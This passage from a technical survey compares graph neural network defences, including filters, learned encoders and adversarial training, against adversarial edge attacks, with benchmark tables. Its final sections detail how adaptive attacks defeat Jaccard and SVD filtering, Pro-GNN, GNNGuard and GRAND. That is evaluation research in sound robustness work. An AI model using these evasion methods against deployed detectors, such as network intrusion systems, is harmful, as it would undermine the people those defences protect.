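In tests on Cora, GRAND remained more accurate than a GCN under both Metattack and random edge additions, even without the consistency loss, which suggests that random dropping provides part of the benefit. Neither attack was tailored to GRAND's design.

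GRAND's computation grows linearly with the numbers of nodes and edges, multiplied by the number of copies. *GRAND+* (2022) describes a version for larger graphs that precomputes sparse approximations of the propagation matrix and trains on small batches of nodes.

### Encoders trained without labels

A defender may want to train an encoder before any labels exist, or use one encoder for several tasks. The encoder is then usually trained to preserve as much information about the graph as possible. Mutual information $I(S;Z)$ measures how much knowing the representations $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the graph $S$. *Graph Representation Learning via Graphical Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) defines a version of mutual information that covers both features and links, and trains an encoder to maximise it.

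Computing mutual information exactly is infeasible for large representations, so most methods estimate it with a discriminator trained to distinguish true pairs from mismatched ones, much as STABLE does. This objective does not penalize an encoder for preserving the attacker's edges along with the true ones.

Jiarong Xu and colleagues added an attacker in *Unsupervised Adversarially Robust Representation Learning on Graphs* (2020). For an encoder $e$, they measure vulnerability as

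$$I(S;e(S))-\min_{S'}I(S';e(S')),$$

where $S'$ ranges over the graphs within the budget. If the representations hold 5 bits of information about the clean graph but only 2 bits about the worst attacked graph, the vulnerability is 3 bits. Training keeps the information about the clean graph high and the vulnerability low. This is again a min-max problem, with information in place of classification error.

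The second term has a drawback, because $I(S';e(S'))$ counts everything the representations preserve about the attacked graph, including its false edges. If $Z'$ is the encoder's output for $S'$ and depends on nothing else, then

$$I(S';Z')=I(S;Z')+I(S';Z'\mid S).$$

The first part is information about the clean graph. The second is information in $Z'$ about the attack, meaning what it reveals about the attacked graph that the clean graph does not determine. *Toward Enhanced Robustness in Unsupervised Graph Representation Learning* (2022) maximises $I(S;Z')$ and $I(S;Z)$ while minimising an upper bound on $I(S';Z'\mid S)$. Its estimator compares nodes with summaries of subgraphs, since an attack can make it harder to tell true pairs from mismatched ones. The defender needs the clean graph to separate the two parts.

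Contrastive methods have a similar goal. They train the encoder on pairs of altered graphs, called views, so that a node gets similar vectors in both views and different nodes get distinct vectors. ARIEL adds an adversarial view, which an attack generates to make this task as hard as possible, and a loss term that stabilizes training. SP-AGCL also uses an adversarial view and adds another that links nodes with similar features. Adversarial edges mostly join nodes with dissimilar features, so without this extra view, training can teach the encoder to ignore feature similarity, which is useful when the edges are unreliable.

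Training on adversarial views doesn't guarantee robust classification. The attack used in training maximises the contrastive loss, while a real attacker wants wrong labels and can differentiate through both the encoder and the classifier on top of it. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (2023), Guerranti and colleagues tested contrastive encoders with adaptive evasion attacks of this kind on edges and found no consistent advantage over conventionally trained GNNs. Each contrastive method therefore needs its own adaptive test to support a claim that it makes graph encoders robust.

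### Limiting how much the weights amplify a change

GCORN (graph convolutional orthonormal robust network) limits the model's sensitivity without simulating an attack. In *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, Abbahaddou (2025) links the expected robustness of a GCN to how close its weight matrices are to orthonormal, and GCORN enforces this property during training. It mainly targets attacks on node features.

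The columns of an orthonormal matrix have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so multiplying by the matrix never makes a vector longer. The effect on a two-layer GCN follows from a standard bound. The largest singular value of $\hat{A}$ is 1, and ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs. If an attacker changes the features from $X$ to $X'$, the scores before the softmax therefore change by at most

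$$\lVert W^{(0)}\rVert\,\lVert W^{(1)}\rVert\,\lVert X'-X\rVert_F,$$

where $\lVert W\rVert$ is the largest singular value of $W$. With singular values of 3 and 2, the model can amplify a change sixfold. With orthonormal matrices, it cannot amplify the change at all.

A small bound isn't enough on its own. Halving the weights of the second layer would halve the bound but also halve the gaps between the class scores, so the attacker would need the same change as before. Orthonormality is more useful because it prevents the weights from stretching some directions far more than others. Such uneven stretching would give the attacker especially sensitive combinations of words to alter.

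False edges are different because they change $\hat{A}$, and so change what a node receives before the weights act on it. The toy classifier at the start of this report had no weights to amplify an error, yet two false edges changed its prediction. Orthonormal weights can keep later layers from magnifying such an error, but they cannot remove it. Abbahaddou also derives a bound for attacks that change edges and features together.

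### An applied case: network intrusion detection

*Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Galli, Venturi and colleagues, 2025) applies a simpler kind of adversarial training to computer networks. Each node is a network endpoint, and each edge is a record of traffic between two endpoints, with features such as duration and number of bytes. The GNN classifies edges, rather than nodes, as harmless or malicious. An attacker who controls a computer inside the network can hide malicious traffic by opening ordinary connections to random machines, which changes the neighbourhood that the GNN examines.

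Galli and colleagues train the detector on clean data for 100 rounds. For the next 100 rounds, they add growing numbers of altered copies of harmless traffic records. Each copy keeps the original's traffic features but has new endpoints, drawn from the least connected nodes in the network. The researchers expect attackers to favour these nodes because they have few other connections that could reveal the attack.

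This procedure uses a fixed rule to generate the altered edges, without gradients or an inner maximisation to find the worst case. It therefore takes little compute, but it gives no assurance against a cleverer attacker. Altering edges rather than traffic features also keeps the records realistic, since changing the features directly could produce records that no real connection would generate.

The largest gain was for the Menti botnet, whose operator hides malicious traffic among harmless connections. The detector's average detection rate across all attack strengths rose from 0.027 to 0.926. Gains for other kinds of malicious traffic varied, and no hardened detector was perfect. On unattacked data, the average F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, rose from 0.959 to 0.962 on one dataset and from 0.994 to 0.995 on the other.

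The attackers in these tests could not see the detector's predictions or training data, and their most damaging method was to add harmless edges much like those used in training. Galli and colleagues themselves warn that adversarial training generally works only against predictable attacks that resemble the training examples.

### A clean graph to train on

Adversarial training also assumes that the training graph is clean or nearly so. Gosch et al. and Galli et al. both begin with rounds on unaltered data and test only attacks made after training. If the graph is already poisoned, the model fits the attacker's edges in the first rounds, self-training spreads the resulting errors to unlabelled nodes, and every simulated attack starts from the poisoned graph.

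A large perturbation budget during training gives some protection in principle. If the attacker has changed 5% of the edges and the defender trains against changes of up to 20%, the min-max objective covers the clean graph, so a low worst-case loss would guarantee a low loss on that graph's labelled nodes. But the guarantee does not cover unlabelled nodes, and the defender may not reach a low worst-case loss on a badly poisoned graph, especially since Metattack chooses its edges specifically to undermine training.

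Unlike adversarial training, Jaccard and SVD filtering need no clean example, but they don't prepare the classifier for an attack that gets past the filter. A defender who suspects poisoning could filter the graph first and then train adversarially on the result, but that graph would still contain any false edges the filter kept and lack any true edges it deleted.

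## Results against attacks not designed for the defence

Most published comparisons of the two families use transfer attacks. Three of these cover both filters and several learned models. Jin and colleagues published the oldest in 2020 with Pro-GNN, and the other two date from 2026. Each paper introduces a new defence, with settings tuned for it, that ranks first in most of the paper's tests. The order of the other methods is therefore more informative than the winner, and it differs between papers.

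### Pro-GNN's comparison

Jin and colleagues poisoned citation graphs with Metattack and trained every model on them. They tuned the Jaccard filter's threshold and the SVD filter's rank on validation nodes. The table gives accuracy averaged over ten runs.

| Graph, share of edges changed | GCN | Jaccard | SVD | RGCN | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 0% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 80.6% | 83.1% | 83.0% |
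| Cora, 5% | 76.6% | 79.1% | 78.4% | 77.4% | 82.3% |
| Cora, 25% | 47.5% | 60.8% | 52.1% | 50.5% | 69.7% |
| Citeseer, 0% | 72.0% | 72.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 73.3% |
| Citeseer, 5% | 70.9% | 70.5% | 68.8% | 70.5% | 72.9% |
| Citeseer, 25% | 56.9% | 59.9% | 57.2% | 55.4% | 69.0% |
| PubMed, 0% | 87.2% | 87.1% | 83.4% | 86.2% | 87.3% |
| PubMed, 5% | 83.1% | 86.4% | 83.4% | 81.1% | 87.2% |
| PubMed, 25% | 75.5% | 83.7% | 82.7% | 68.0% | 86.8% |

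Pro-GNN leads in every attacked row, and Jaccard filtering beats SVD filtering in every row. RGCN does worse than Jaccard filtering in every attacked row except Citeseer at 5%, where they tie, so a learned encoder does not always beat filtering. On Polblogs, where Jaccard filtering does not apply, SVD filtering helped a great deal at 5% (89.1%, against 73.1% for the GCN) but not at 25% (48.7% against 49.2%).

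With enough edges changed, both filters are less accurate than a model that ignores the edges. Jin and colleagues compared Pro-GNN with such a model, a GCN without edges, whose accuracy is 62.1% on Cora, 63.8% on Citeseer and 84.1% on PubMed at every attack budget. Jaccard filtering falls below this baseline somewhere between 20% and 25% of edges changed on Cora, and between 15% and 20% on the other two graphs. SVD filtering falls below it at smaller budgets, and on PubMed it is below it before any attack. Pro-GNN stays above it throughout.

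### The same attack in a later paper

Jia and colleagues tested their own filter, KCES, against the same attack at the same 25% budget. Their undefended GCN had almost the same clean accuracy on Cora as the one from 2020 (83.7% and 83.5%), so the two set-ups look comparable, but the results under attack differ.

| Method | Cora, 2020 | Cora, 2026 | Citeseer, 2020 | Citeseer, 2026 | PubMed, 2020 | PubMed, 2026 |
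|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 47.5% | 53.1% | 56.9% | 57.6% | 75.5% | 46.1% |
| Jaccard | 60.8% | 75.3% | 59.9% | 70.1% | 83.7% | 84.2% |
| SVD | 52.1% | 61.9% | 57.2% | 66.3% | 82.7% | 82.8% |
| RGCN | 50.5% | 51.4% | 55.4% | 56.8% | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| Pro-GNN | 69.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 66.3% | 86.8% | 72.1% |

Pro-GNN beat Jaccard filtering by nine points on Cora in the 2020 paper but trailed it by twelve in the 2026 paper. A weaker attack cannot fully explain the reversal, because the undefended GCN's accuracy differs by less than six points between the two papers. The 2026 paper may have used a stricter filter threshold. Pro-GNN's accuracy also depends heavily on its settings, as its poor results with default values showed.

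On PubMed, the 2026 attack lowered the undefended GCN's accuracy by nearly 30 points more than the 2020 attack did, perhaps because Jin and colleagues used an approximate version of Metattack on that dataset to save memory. Yet both filters finished within a point of their earlier results. This could happen if the filters delete most of the false edges, since an edge's harmfulness hardly matters once it is deleted, or if the classifier relies mainly on PubMed's words. The filters' accuracies of 84.2% and 82.8% are close to the 84.1% that Jin and colleagues got without edges.

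Among the other learned models in the 2026 comparison, only GNNGuard and AirGNN beat Pro-GNN on any citation graph under Metattack, and both did so on Cora and PubMed but not on Citeseer. GNNGuard reached 70.8% on Cora and 83.4% on PubMed. AirGNN, which adjusts how much each node mixes in its neighbours' features, reached 63.8% and 84.8%. Of these four results, only AirGNN's on PubMed was better than Jaccard filtering's, by less than a point. KCES, the preprocessing filter proposed in the same paper, came first on all three citation graphs, with 83.0% on Cora, 71.9% on Citeseer and 86.5% on PubMed. Pro-GNN, which learns a graph, also came first in the paper that proposed it.

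The methods' results differed much less under random changes to a quarter of the edges. On Cora, the GCN reached 77.6%, Jaccard filtering 77.4%, SVD filtering 78.9% and Pro-GNN 79.6%.

The results on Flickr, a larger graph, warrant more caution than Jia and colleagues show. An undefended GCN had 56.2% accuracy on the clean graph, and random changes to 25% of the edges raised it to 62.8%. Jaccard filtering reached 74.0% on the clean graph and 74.9% under Metattack. The original edges evidently reduce a GCN's accuracy even without an attacker, as Jia and colleagues suggest when they call some of them noisy or redundant. A method could therefore score well by discarding most of the edges, but the comparison doesn't include an MLP, which would help test this.

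### Min-Max attacks

In *GJDNet*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the filters against Min-Max, an attack related to PGD that keeps updating the surrogate's weights while it optimises the edges. Their model, GJDNet, projects the features into three learned subspaces, combines neighbours separately in each, and excludes neighbours whose similarity is unusual for the neighbourhood. An extra loss term pulls each class into a compact sphere. The table also includes SimPGCN, a GNN that adds a second graph linking nodes with similar features.

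| Graph, share of edges changed | GCN | Jaccard | SVD | RGCN | SimPGCN | GJDNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 0% | 83.3% | 83.7% | 82.7% | 84.2% | 82.9% | 85.6% |
| Cora, 5% | 82.5% | 83.0% | 81.8% | 83.5% | 81.6% | 85.5% |
| Cora, 25% | 73.9% | 74.2% | 74.1% | 74.5% | 75.2% | 77.7% |
| PubMed, 0% | 85.9% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 88.2% |
| PubMed, 5% | 80.0% | 80.2% | 79.9% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 84.8% |
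| PubMed, 25% | 62.5% | 62.7% | 62.9% | 62.7% | 77.1% | 68.0% |
| Texas, 0% | 46.4% | 55.0% | 49.4% | 55.2% | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| Texas, 5% | 45.7% | 52.1% | 46.8% | 52.5% | 57.3% | 64.9% |
| Texas, 25% | 41.6% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 48.0% | 53.8% | 60.5% |

On the three citation graphs, Jaccard filtering stays within half a point of the undefended GCN at every budget, including zero, probably because the filter deleted almost nothing. Jia and colleagues also used the Min-Max attack on PubMed with a 25% budget. Jaccard filtering reached 84.5% and SVD filtering 80.5%, while the GCN fell to 55.7%. Cui and colleagues gave every method the same depth, learning rate and number of training rounds. This makes the networks comparable but does not ensure that a filter has a sensible threshold, so their results are weak evidence of what either filter can do.

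GJDNet loses its lead to SimPGCN on PubMed once the attacker changes 10% of the edges. Its lead is also uncertain because GJDNet can refuse to classify a node that lies outside every class's sphere, and the GJDNet paper does not explain how rejected nodes count towards accuracy. Under a 5% Min-Max attack, it rejected between 46% and 78% of the perturbed test nodes, depending on the graph.

This comparison again includes no MLP. The GCN's clean accuracy on PubMed (85.9%) is close to the 87.2% that Jin and colleagues report, which suggests that the two studies used a similar share of labelled nodes. If so, an MLP, which ignores the edges, would reach roughly 84%, more than any method in this comparison reached after the attacker changed 10% of the edges.

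Texas, a small graph of web pages, is one of four heterophilous graphs in the study. Cui and colleagues found that attacks on such graphs tend to add edges between similar nodes, the reverse of what they do to citation graphs. A Jaccard filter would keep those edges and delete legitimate ones. The filter still beat the undefended GCN on all four graphs, even without an attack, so deleting legitimate edges apparently helped overall.

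### Running time and memory

Jia and colleagues timed the methods on PubMed after Metattack had changed 10% of the edges. The times cover any preprocessing and 200 rounds of training.

| Method | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 2.3 s | 1,484 MB |
| Jaccard | 3.5 s | 1,490 MB |
| KCES | 6.4 s | 1,539 MB |
| SVD | 6.6 s | 6,266 MB |
| RGCN | 9.6 s | 8,950 MB |
| GNNGuard | 415 s | 9,689 MB |
| Pro-GNN | 7,340 s | 17,518 MB |

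Pro-GNN took two hours, about 2,100 times as long as Jaccard filtering. On ogbn-arxiv it ran out of memory, while both filters finished.

GNNGuard's 415 seconds may be due more to the code than to the method. In Ngo and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, GNNGuard trained on PubMed in 4.4 seconds. Among the other learned models, GRAND took 93 seconds, and RUNG and GCORN each took over an hour. RUNG's computation should grow linearly with the size of the graph, but it took 33 times as long on PubMed as on Cora, which has about a seventh of the nodes. Part of this may be due to different numbers of training rounds, because Ngo and colleagues stopped each run when validation results no longer improved.

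### A benchmark with tuned models

Ngo and colleagues tried to remove some of these inconsistencies. They compare no defence of their own, although members of the team developed two of the seven attacks. The study comprises 453,461 training runs on six graphs: Cora, Citeseer, PubMed, Chameleon, Squirrel and ogbn-arxiv. More than three quarters of the runs (354,501) were used only to choose settings, including 2,187 combinations for the undefended GCN on each data split.

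The experiments on the five smaller graphs used five random splits, with 10% of nodes for training, 10% for validation and the rest for testing, and repeated each test three times. For each trained model, the attacks targeted 50 nodes that the model had classified correctly, ten from each of five groups: highest degree, lowest degree, largest margin, smallest margin and random. The seven attacks include Nettack, PGD and PR-BCD. Of the other four, FGA flips the edge with the largest gradient, SGA searches only a small part of the graph around the target, GOttack restricts Nettack's search to nodes with certain structural roles, and L1D-RND is a deliberately naive baseline. Each attack uses the same surrogate regardless of which model it targets, so these are transfer attacks.

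The abstract mentions eight defences, but the body and appendix list nine: Jaccard filtering, GARNET, GNNGuard, RUNG, RGCN, GRAND, GCORN, ElasticGNN and NoisyGNN, which adds random noise to the model. Jaccard filtering was tested only on the three citation graphs. Ngo and colleagues did not test SVD filtering, which the appendix mentions as a further defence. The most closely related method in the benchmark is GARNET. The benchmark also omits Pro-GNN and STABLE. They left out adversarial training because it needs a clean graph.

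Their measure is the misclassification rate, the share of targets whose prediction the attack changes from correct to incorrect, so lower is better for the defender. The table gives this rate for poisoning with one changed edge per target, averaged over the seven attacks.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 29.4% | 29.9% | 30.3% | 41.6% | 43.8% |
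| Jaccard filtering | 24.0% | 26.7% | 29.0% | – | – |
| GARNET | 20.5% | 21.5% | 16.5% | 21.9% | 26.1% |
| GNNGuard | 8.2% | 4.5% | 5.1% | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| RUNG | 18.8% | 19.0% | – | 13.6% | 12.3% |
| RGCN | 30.2% | 27.2% | 31.2% | 33.7% | 31.6% |
| GRAND | 20.8% | 23.5% | 20.6% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| GCORN | 22.7% | 20.0% | – | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| ElasticGNN | 25.7% | 27.3% | 21.2% | 25.1% | 22.9% |
| NoisyGNN | 26.1% | 29.5% | 16.0% | 61.8% | 49.8% |

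GNNGuard performs far better than the other defences on the citation graphs, with an average rate of 5.92% under poisoning and 5.01% under evasion. RGCN, also a learned encoder, is no better than an undefended GCN on two of the three graphs. With five changed edges, the rate averaged over both settings is 17.6% for GNNGuard, 33.2% for RUNG, 40.9% for GRAND, 45.2% for GARNET, 50.9% for Jaccard filtering and 55.6% for RGCN. Four undefended models average 52.2% at that budget, so Jaccard filtering offers almost no protection. RUNG's figure excludes PubMed, where it exceeded the 120-hour limit.

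The way Ngo and colleagues tuned the models probably explains part of the filter's weak showing. They chose settings by accuracy on clean validation nodes, which favours a low threshold, because a higher one deletes true edges and brings no visible benefit. Tuning on the poisoned graph would hardly have changed the choice. A single false edge at one test node has next to no effect on validation accuracy, whereas Metattack damages the validation nodes as well and so shows the defender that a stricter filter would help. (The appendix also describes the filter as deleting edges whose score exceeds the threshold, the reverse of the original rule. This is presumably a slip in the writing, since a filter that really worked that way would remove the most trustworthy edges.)

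### A naive attack that often wins

The L1D-RND attack picks edges at random among nodes that it selects by degree and features, without training a surrogate model or computing gradients. It attacks 50 Cora nodes in 0.17 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for Nettack and 159 seconds for PR-BCD.

This attack was the weakest of the seven against an undefended GCN on Cora, causing a misclassification rate of 13.2% under evasion, compared with 26% to 32% for the others. But against defended models on the citation graphs, it caused the highest rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. Against GRAND, it caused the highest rate in 26 of 30 cases.

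A gradient attack computed on a GCN may use its budget on edges that the defence neutralises, and a nearly random edge can then do more harm. Low error rates under Nettack or PGD can therefore reflect a poor match between the surrogate and target models. Ngo and colleagues take the result as a reason to doubt how much the more elaborate attacks have gained, but it casts equal doubt on the defences' scores.

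The naive attack ranked last against Jaccard filtering in both settings, presumably because its false neighbours share few words with the target, so the filter deletes them.

### Zero errors on Chameleon

GNNGuard's rate on Chameleon is exactly zero for every attack and budget. Ngo and colleagues traced this to its pruning step. Linked pages in this heterophilous graph have dissimilar features, so GNNGuard deletes all the edges, including the attacker's, and the attack has no effect.

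A low misclassification rate under attack, measured as the share of correct predictions that the attack overturns, does not show useful robustness if the model makes few correct predictions to begin with. Suppose one model classifies 400 of 1,000 nodes correctly without using edges, and an attack overturns none of those predictions. Another model classifies 700 correctly, and the attack overturns 20% of them, leaving 560. The first model has the lower misclassification rate, 0% against 20%, but the second classifies more nodes correctly both before and after the attack. A classifier that assigned every node to the same class would also have a rate of 0%, because the attack could not change its predictions.

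An MLP also scores zero, so a defence that deletes most of the graph needs the usual accuracy comparison with an MLP, but the benchmark doesn't include one. The same comparison would be useful for GNNGuard on citation graphs, where heavy pruning could explain some of its lead. In the comparison by Jia and colleagues, GNNGuard had 78.9% accuracy on the clean Cora graph, nearly five points less than a plain GCN, which would be expected if it deleted many true edges.

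Ngo and colleagues name RUNG as the best defence on heterophilous graphs, with rates under 2% in evasion attacks. That figure raises the same doubt, because RUNG falls back on an MLP's prediction when all of a node's neighbours are too distant. Part of the appendix wrongly describes RUNG's fall from 18.6% on the citation graphs to 1.5% on the heterophilous ones as a decline in performance, and a rise in GARNET's rate as an improvement. The appendix also states that Jaccard filtering collapses under heterophily. That is plausible, but the benchmark has no data on it, because an implementation error kept the filter out of those tests.

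On Squirrel, GNNGuard's rate is 31.4%, the third worst of the eight defences tested. The same rule thus comes first on one heterophilous graph and near the bottom on another. (The tables give identical averages and spreads for evasion and poisoning in this case, which may be a copying error.)

### Which nodes the attacker targets

Attacks on well-connected nodes mostly fail. In the poisoning tests on citation graphs, the average misclassification rate for the highest-degree nodes ranged from 5% to 28%, even without a defence. When Ngo and colleagues let attackers alter features instead of edges, the success rate was 11.9% on high-degree nodes and 94.9% on low-degree ones. The average success rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of targets. If an attack succeeds on 80% of poorly connected nodes and 10% of well-connected ones, its overall success rate is 66% when four-fifths of the targets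 are poorly connected and 24% when one-fifth are.

The papers behind the earlier tables used an extreme version of the second kind of mix. Jin et al. and Jia et al. both ran Nettack only on nodes with more than ten neighbours, which are the safest in the graph. A defence can do well in this test and still fail on a typical node in Cora.

Yet degree does not explain every disagreement. Jia and colleagues measured 76.7% accuracy for Jaccard filtering and 62.7% for GNNGuard on Nettack's targets in Cora, whereas Zhang and Zitnik, and later Ngo and colleagues, found GNNGuard well ahead. GNNGuard should do better on well-connected targets, because its relative weights have more neighbours to compare, so restricting the test to those nodes should have helped it. Different settings or code seem more likely causes, especially given the hundredfold gap in running time.

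### Tuning and the undefended baseline

Ngo and colleagues repeated their attacks on undefended models whose settings were fixed rather than tuned. On Cora and Citeseer, the tuned models were generally more vulnerable than the fixed ones. For GIN under SGA poisoning, the two differed by an average of 15.3%. On PubMed, tuning sometimes made models harder to attack, notably GraphSAGE, a GNN that keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbours' average. This may be because edges contribute much more to accuracy on Cora than on PubMed, so tuning for clean accuracy on Cora selects models that rely more on edges.

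Comparisons that use only a GCN as the undefended model will overstate the benefit of some defences, because another ordinary GNN can be more robust without any defence. Across the three citation graphs and all five budgets, Nettack poisoning misled GraphSAGE on 48% of targets, compared with 53% to 57% for the other three undefended models. Switching to another ordinary GNN can thus improve robustness more than Jaccard filtering or RGCN did in the same benchmark.

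### Homophily and the ranking of attacks

On undefended models, changing one edge did more damage on heterophilous graphs (34.0% on average) than on homophilous ones (27.8%). Changing five edges did more damage on homophilous graphs (52.2%) than on heterophilous ones (46.9%).

The ranking of the attacks also differed between graph types. Nettack was the strongest of the seven on citation graphs, with an average rank of 1.64, but the second weakest on heterophilous graphs, with 5.48. L1D-RND ranked 6.27 on citation graphs and 2.33 on heterophilous graphs. The contrast between attacks was starkest for an undefended GCN on Squirrel under evasion with one changed edge. Nettack overturned 1.9% of the correct predictions there and PR-BCD overturned 69.9%, so testing with Nettack alone would have suggested that the model needed no defence.

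On ogbn-arxiv, only three attacks and two undefended models finished within 120 hours, so the benchmark does not compare defences on a graph of that size. On this graph, SGA made the undefended GCN misclassify 36.7% of targets with one changed edge and 58.7% with five.

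## Results against attacks designed for the defence

In most of the comparisons so far, the attacker chose edges without considering the defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues built a separate adaptive attack for each of seven defences. On average these attacks lowered measured robustness by 40%, and almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN.

### Seven defences chosen in advance

To avoid testing only weak defences, Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose one from each, usually the most cited, before running any experiment. But they chose two methods that clean the graph without labels, Jaccard filtering and SVD filtering. The other five defences were Pro-GNN, GRAND, GNNGuard, RGCN and a version of Soft-Median that first spreads each node's links over a wider neighbourhood and keeps the 64 strongest. They left out adversarial training,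 partly because an adaptive poisoning attack would have to work through every attack that the defender simulates in a single training run.

The experiments used Cora-ML and Citeseer, with five random splits and 10% of the nodes for training. The Cora-ML graph has 2,485 nodes and a vocabulary of 1,433 words, so it is probably the largest connected component of Cora. Global attacks could change up to 15% of the edges. Local attacks targeted 120 nodes per split, 20 from each of six degree groups, and could make at most twice as many changes as the target had neighbours. The experiments tested each defence against both kinds of attack, as evasion and as poisoning.

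Many defences did poorly with their published settings, so Mujkanovic and colleagues retuned them to resist the adaptive attacks without losing clean accuracy, and tuned the GCN the same way. For each budget, they counted only the most damaging attack they had found, including attacks built for the other defences. The strongest attack was usually PGD for global evasion, and Metattack or PGD on meta-gradients for global poisoning. For local attacks, it was often a greedy search that tries each possible edge flip at the target or its neighbours individually and keeps the most harmful one.

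The local budget grew with the target's degree, so well-connected nodes were no safer than others. The attacks succeeded on about the same share of nodes with five neighbours and five allowed changes as of nodes with one neighbour and one allowed change. Ngo and colleagues allowed the same small number of changes for every target, which helps explain why degree mattered so much in their benchmark.

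### Scoring a defence against the MLP baseline

A defence can look good at one budget and bad at another. To summarise a whole curve for global attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues defined the relative area under the curve (RAUC):

$$\mathrm{RAUC}=\int_0^{b_0}\left(c(b)-a_{\text{MLP}}\right)db.$$

Here $c(b)$ is the model's accuracy under the strongest attack with budget $b$, and $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the accuracy of an MLP. The integral stops at $b_0$, the budget at which the model becomes no better than the MLP, because beyond that the defender should discard the graph. The score is this area, rescaled so that an MLP gets 0% and a model with perfect accuracy gets 100%.

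The two models in this table are invented.

| Edges changed | Model A | Model B | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 75% | 65% |
| 5% | 71% | 72% | 65% |
| 10% | 65% | 68% | 65% |
| 15% | 60% | 65% | 65% |

Model A leads the MLP by 20, 6 and 0 points at budgets of 0%, 5% and 10%. Joining these values with straight lines gives an area of $5\times\frac{20+6}{2}+5\times\frac{6+0}{2}=80$. Model B leads by 10, 7, 3 and 0 points at budgets of 0%, 5%, 10% and 15%, which gives an area of 75. If the scale runs up to a budget of 15%, a perfect classifier leads the MLP by 35 points throughout and has an area of $35\times15=525$. Dividing by this area gives scores of 15.2% for A and 14.3% for B. Model B is one point more accurate than A at 5% and at least three points more accurate at 10% and 15%, but it scores lower because it is ten points less accurate on the clean graph.

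For local attacks, the ordinary area under the accuracy curve is enough, because the attacks break nearly every target within the largest budget.

The 40% drop in these scores is relative, so an RAUC of 15% would fall to 9%. The drop is measured against a transfer attack from an ordinary GCN and was statistically significant in 85% of cases. For the global transfer attack, Mujkanovic and colleagues used whichever of several methods hurt the GCN most, so the usual published tests are probably even weaker.

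### How the attacks got past the filters

Jaccard filtering took about half an hour to break. The attacker only has to ignore every edge whose Jaccard similarity is at or below the filter's threshold. Gradient-based attacks do this automatically, because an edge that the filter deletes has a gradient of zero.

As expected, the resulting false edges joined papers with some words in common, but they joined papers of different classes as often as the false edges in attacks on an undefended GCN did. The filter checks word overlap, which is a poor guide to class when the attacker can choose among all pairs of papers. A graph of 2,485 nodes has about 3.1 million pairs, and an attacker who may change 5% of the edges needs only about 250 of them.

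The same weakness appeared on a larger graph, ogbn-arxiv, where Mujkanovic and colleagues tested a filter based on cosine similarity against PR-BCD. The filter gave some protection against a transfer attack, but under an adaptive attack it did slightly worse than no defence, although they ran this test only once.

SVD filtering took about three days. Nettack wasted its budget on edges that truncation removed, and the gradients of the SVD itself were too unstable to follow. Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the truncation with an approximation while they searched for edges:

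$$(A+\delta A)_r\approx A_r+\delta A\odot W,\qquad W_{ij}=\frac{P_{ii}+P_{jj}}{2},\qquad P=\sum_{k=1}^{r}v_kv_k^\top.$$

The vectors $v_k$ are the leading eigenvectors of the clean adjacency matrix, and $P$ projects onto them. The number $P_{ii}$ lies between 0 and 1 and is high when node $i$ has large entries in those eigenvectors. The weight $W_{ij}$ therefore estimates how much of a change between nodes $i$ and $j$ will survive.

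Suppose 100 papers each have a single link, all to the same survey. This graph has rank 2, so truncation to rank 2 leaves it unchanged. $P_{ii}$ is 1 for the survey and 0.01 for each of the 100 papers. A false edge between two of these papers has a weight of 0.01, and truncation removes about 98% of it. A false edge from the survey to a previously isolated paper has a weight of 0.5, but truncation keeps it in full because a survey with 101 links still makes a graph of rank 2. The weights are only a rough guide, but an attacker can use them to find the right edges. In the experiments too, the strongest attacks on SVD filtering linked nodes of very high degree.

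The damage was far greater than for any other defence. In the two global tests on Cora-ML, with 5% of the edges changed for evasion and 2.5% for poisoning, accuracy fell to 24% in one and 9% in the other. Random guessing among the seven classes would give about 14%. Unlike LowBlow, which makes fractional changes, these attacks stayed within an ordinary edge budget.

Entezari and colleagues argued that an attack on the leading components would be noticeable. Mujkanovic and colleagues replied that a defender who has never seen the clean graph has nothing to compare the attacked one with. They also found that some effective attacks on an undefended GCN changed the large singular values, so the pattern that inspired the filter does not hold reliably even for attacks that were not designed to evade the filter.

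### How the attacks got past the learned defences

The attacker's choice of loss matters a great deal against learned defences. Many earlier attacks maximised cross-entropy, the loss used in training. Suppose a model with two classes gives one node a probability of 0.1 for its true class and another node 0.6. Pushing the first node down to 0.01 raises cross-entropy by 2.3, although the model already misclassifies it. Pushing the second down to 0.4 creates a new error but raises cross-entropy by only 0.4. An attack on cross-entropy therefore uses its budget on nodes that are already misclassified. Mujkanovic and colleagues mostly used losses based on the margin between the true class and the highest-scoring other class, which they chose to level off once a node is clearly misclassified.

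With that change, a direct gradient attack on RGCN succeeded. The researchers made only one other adjustment, raising a constant to keep the poisoning calculations stable.

Pro-GNN was much harder to attack because edges that damaged one trained copy did little damage to another trained from different random weights. The researchers therefore trained several copies and picked one at random for each step of the attack. They started the search from edges that had already harmed a GCN, and they dropped the low-rank penalty during the search because it slowed training and had no usable gradient for the poisoning attack. The final test used the full defence, including the penalty.

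GNNGuard and Soft-Median both hide gradients that an attacker could use. GNNGuard's published code switches off its trainable pruning but still removes edges whose endpoints have a cosine similarity below 0.1, which can block the gradient for every removed edge. Moving this cutoff within the calculation solved the problem. Soft-Median measures distances only to existing neighbours, so it provides no gradient for edges that the attacker might add. Mujkanovic and colleagues extended the distances to all nodes during the search.

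GRAND's random dropping made the poisoning gradients noisy, so the attackers fixed the random numbers and used one altered copy of the features per training round. They also had to start from a graph that had damaged Pro-GNN, because starting from an attack on a GCN was not enough.

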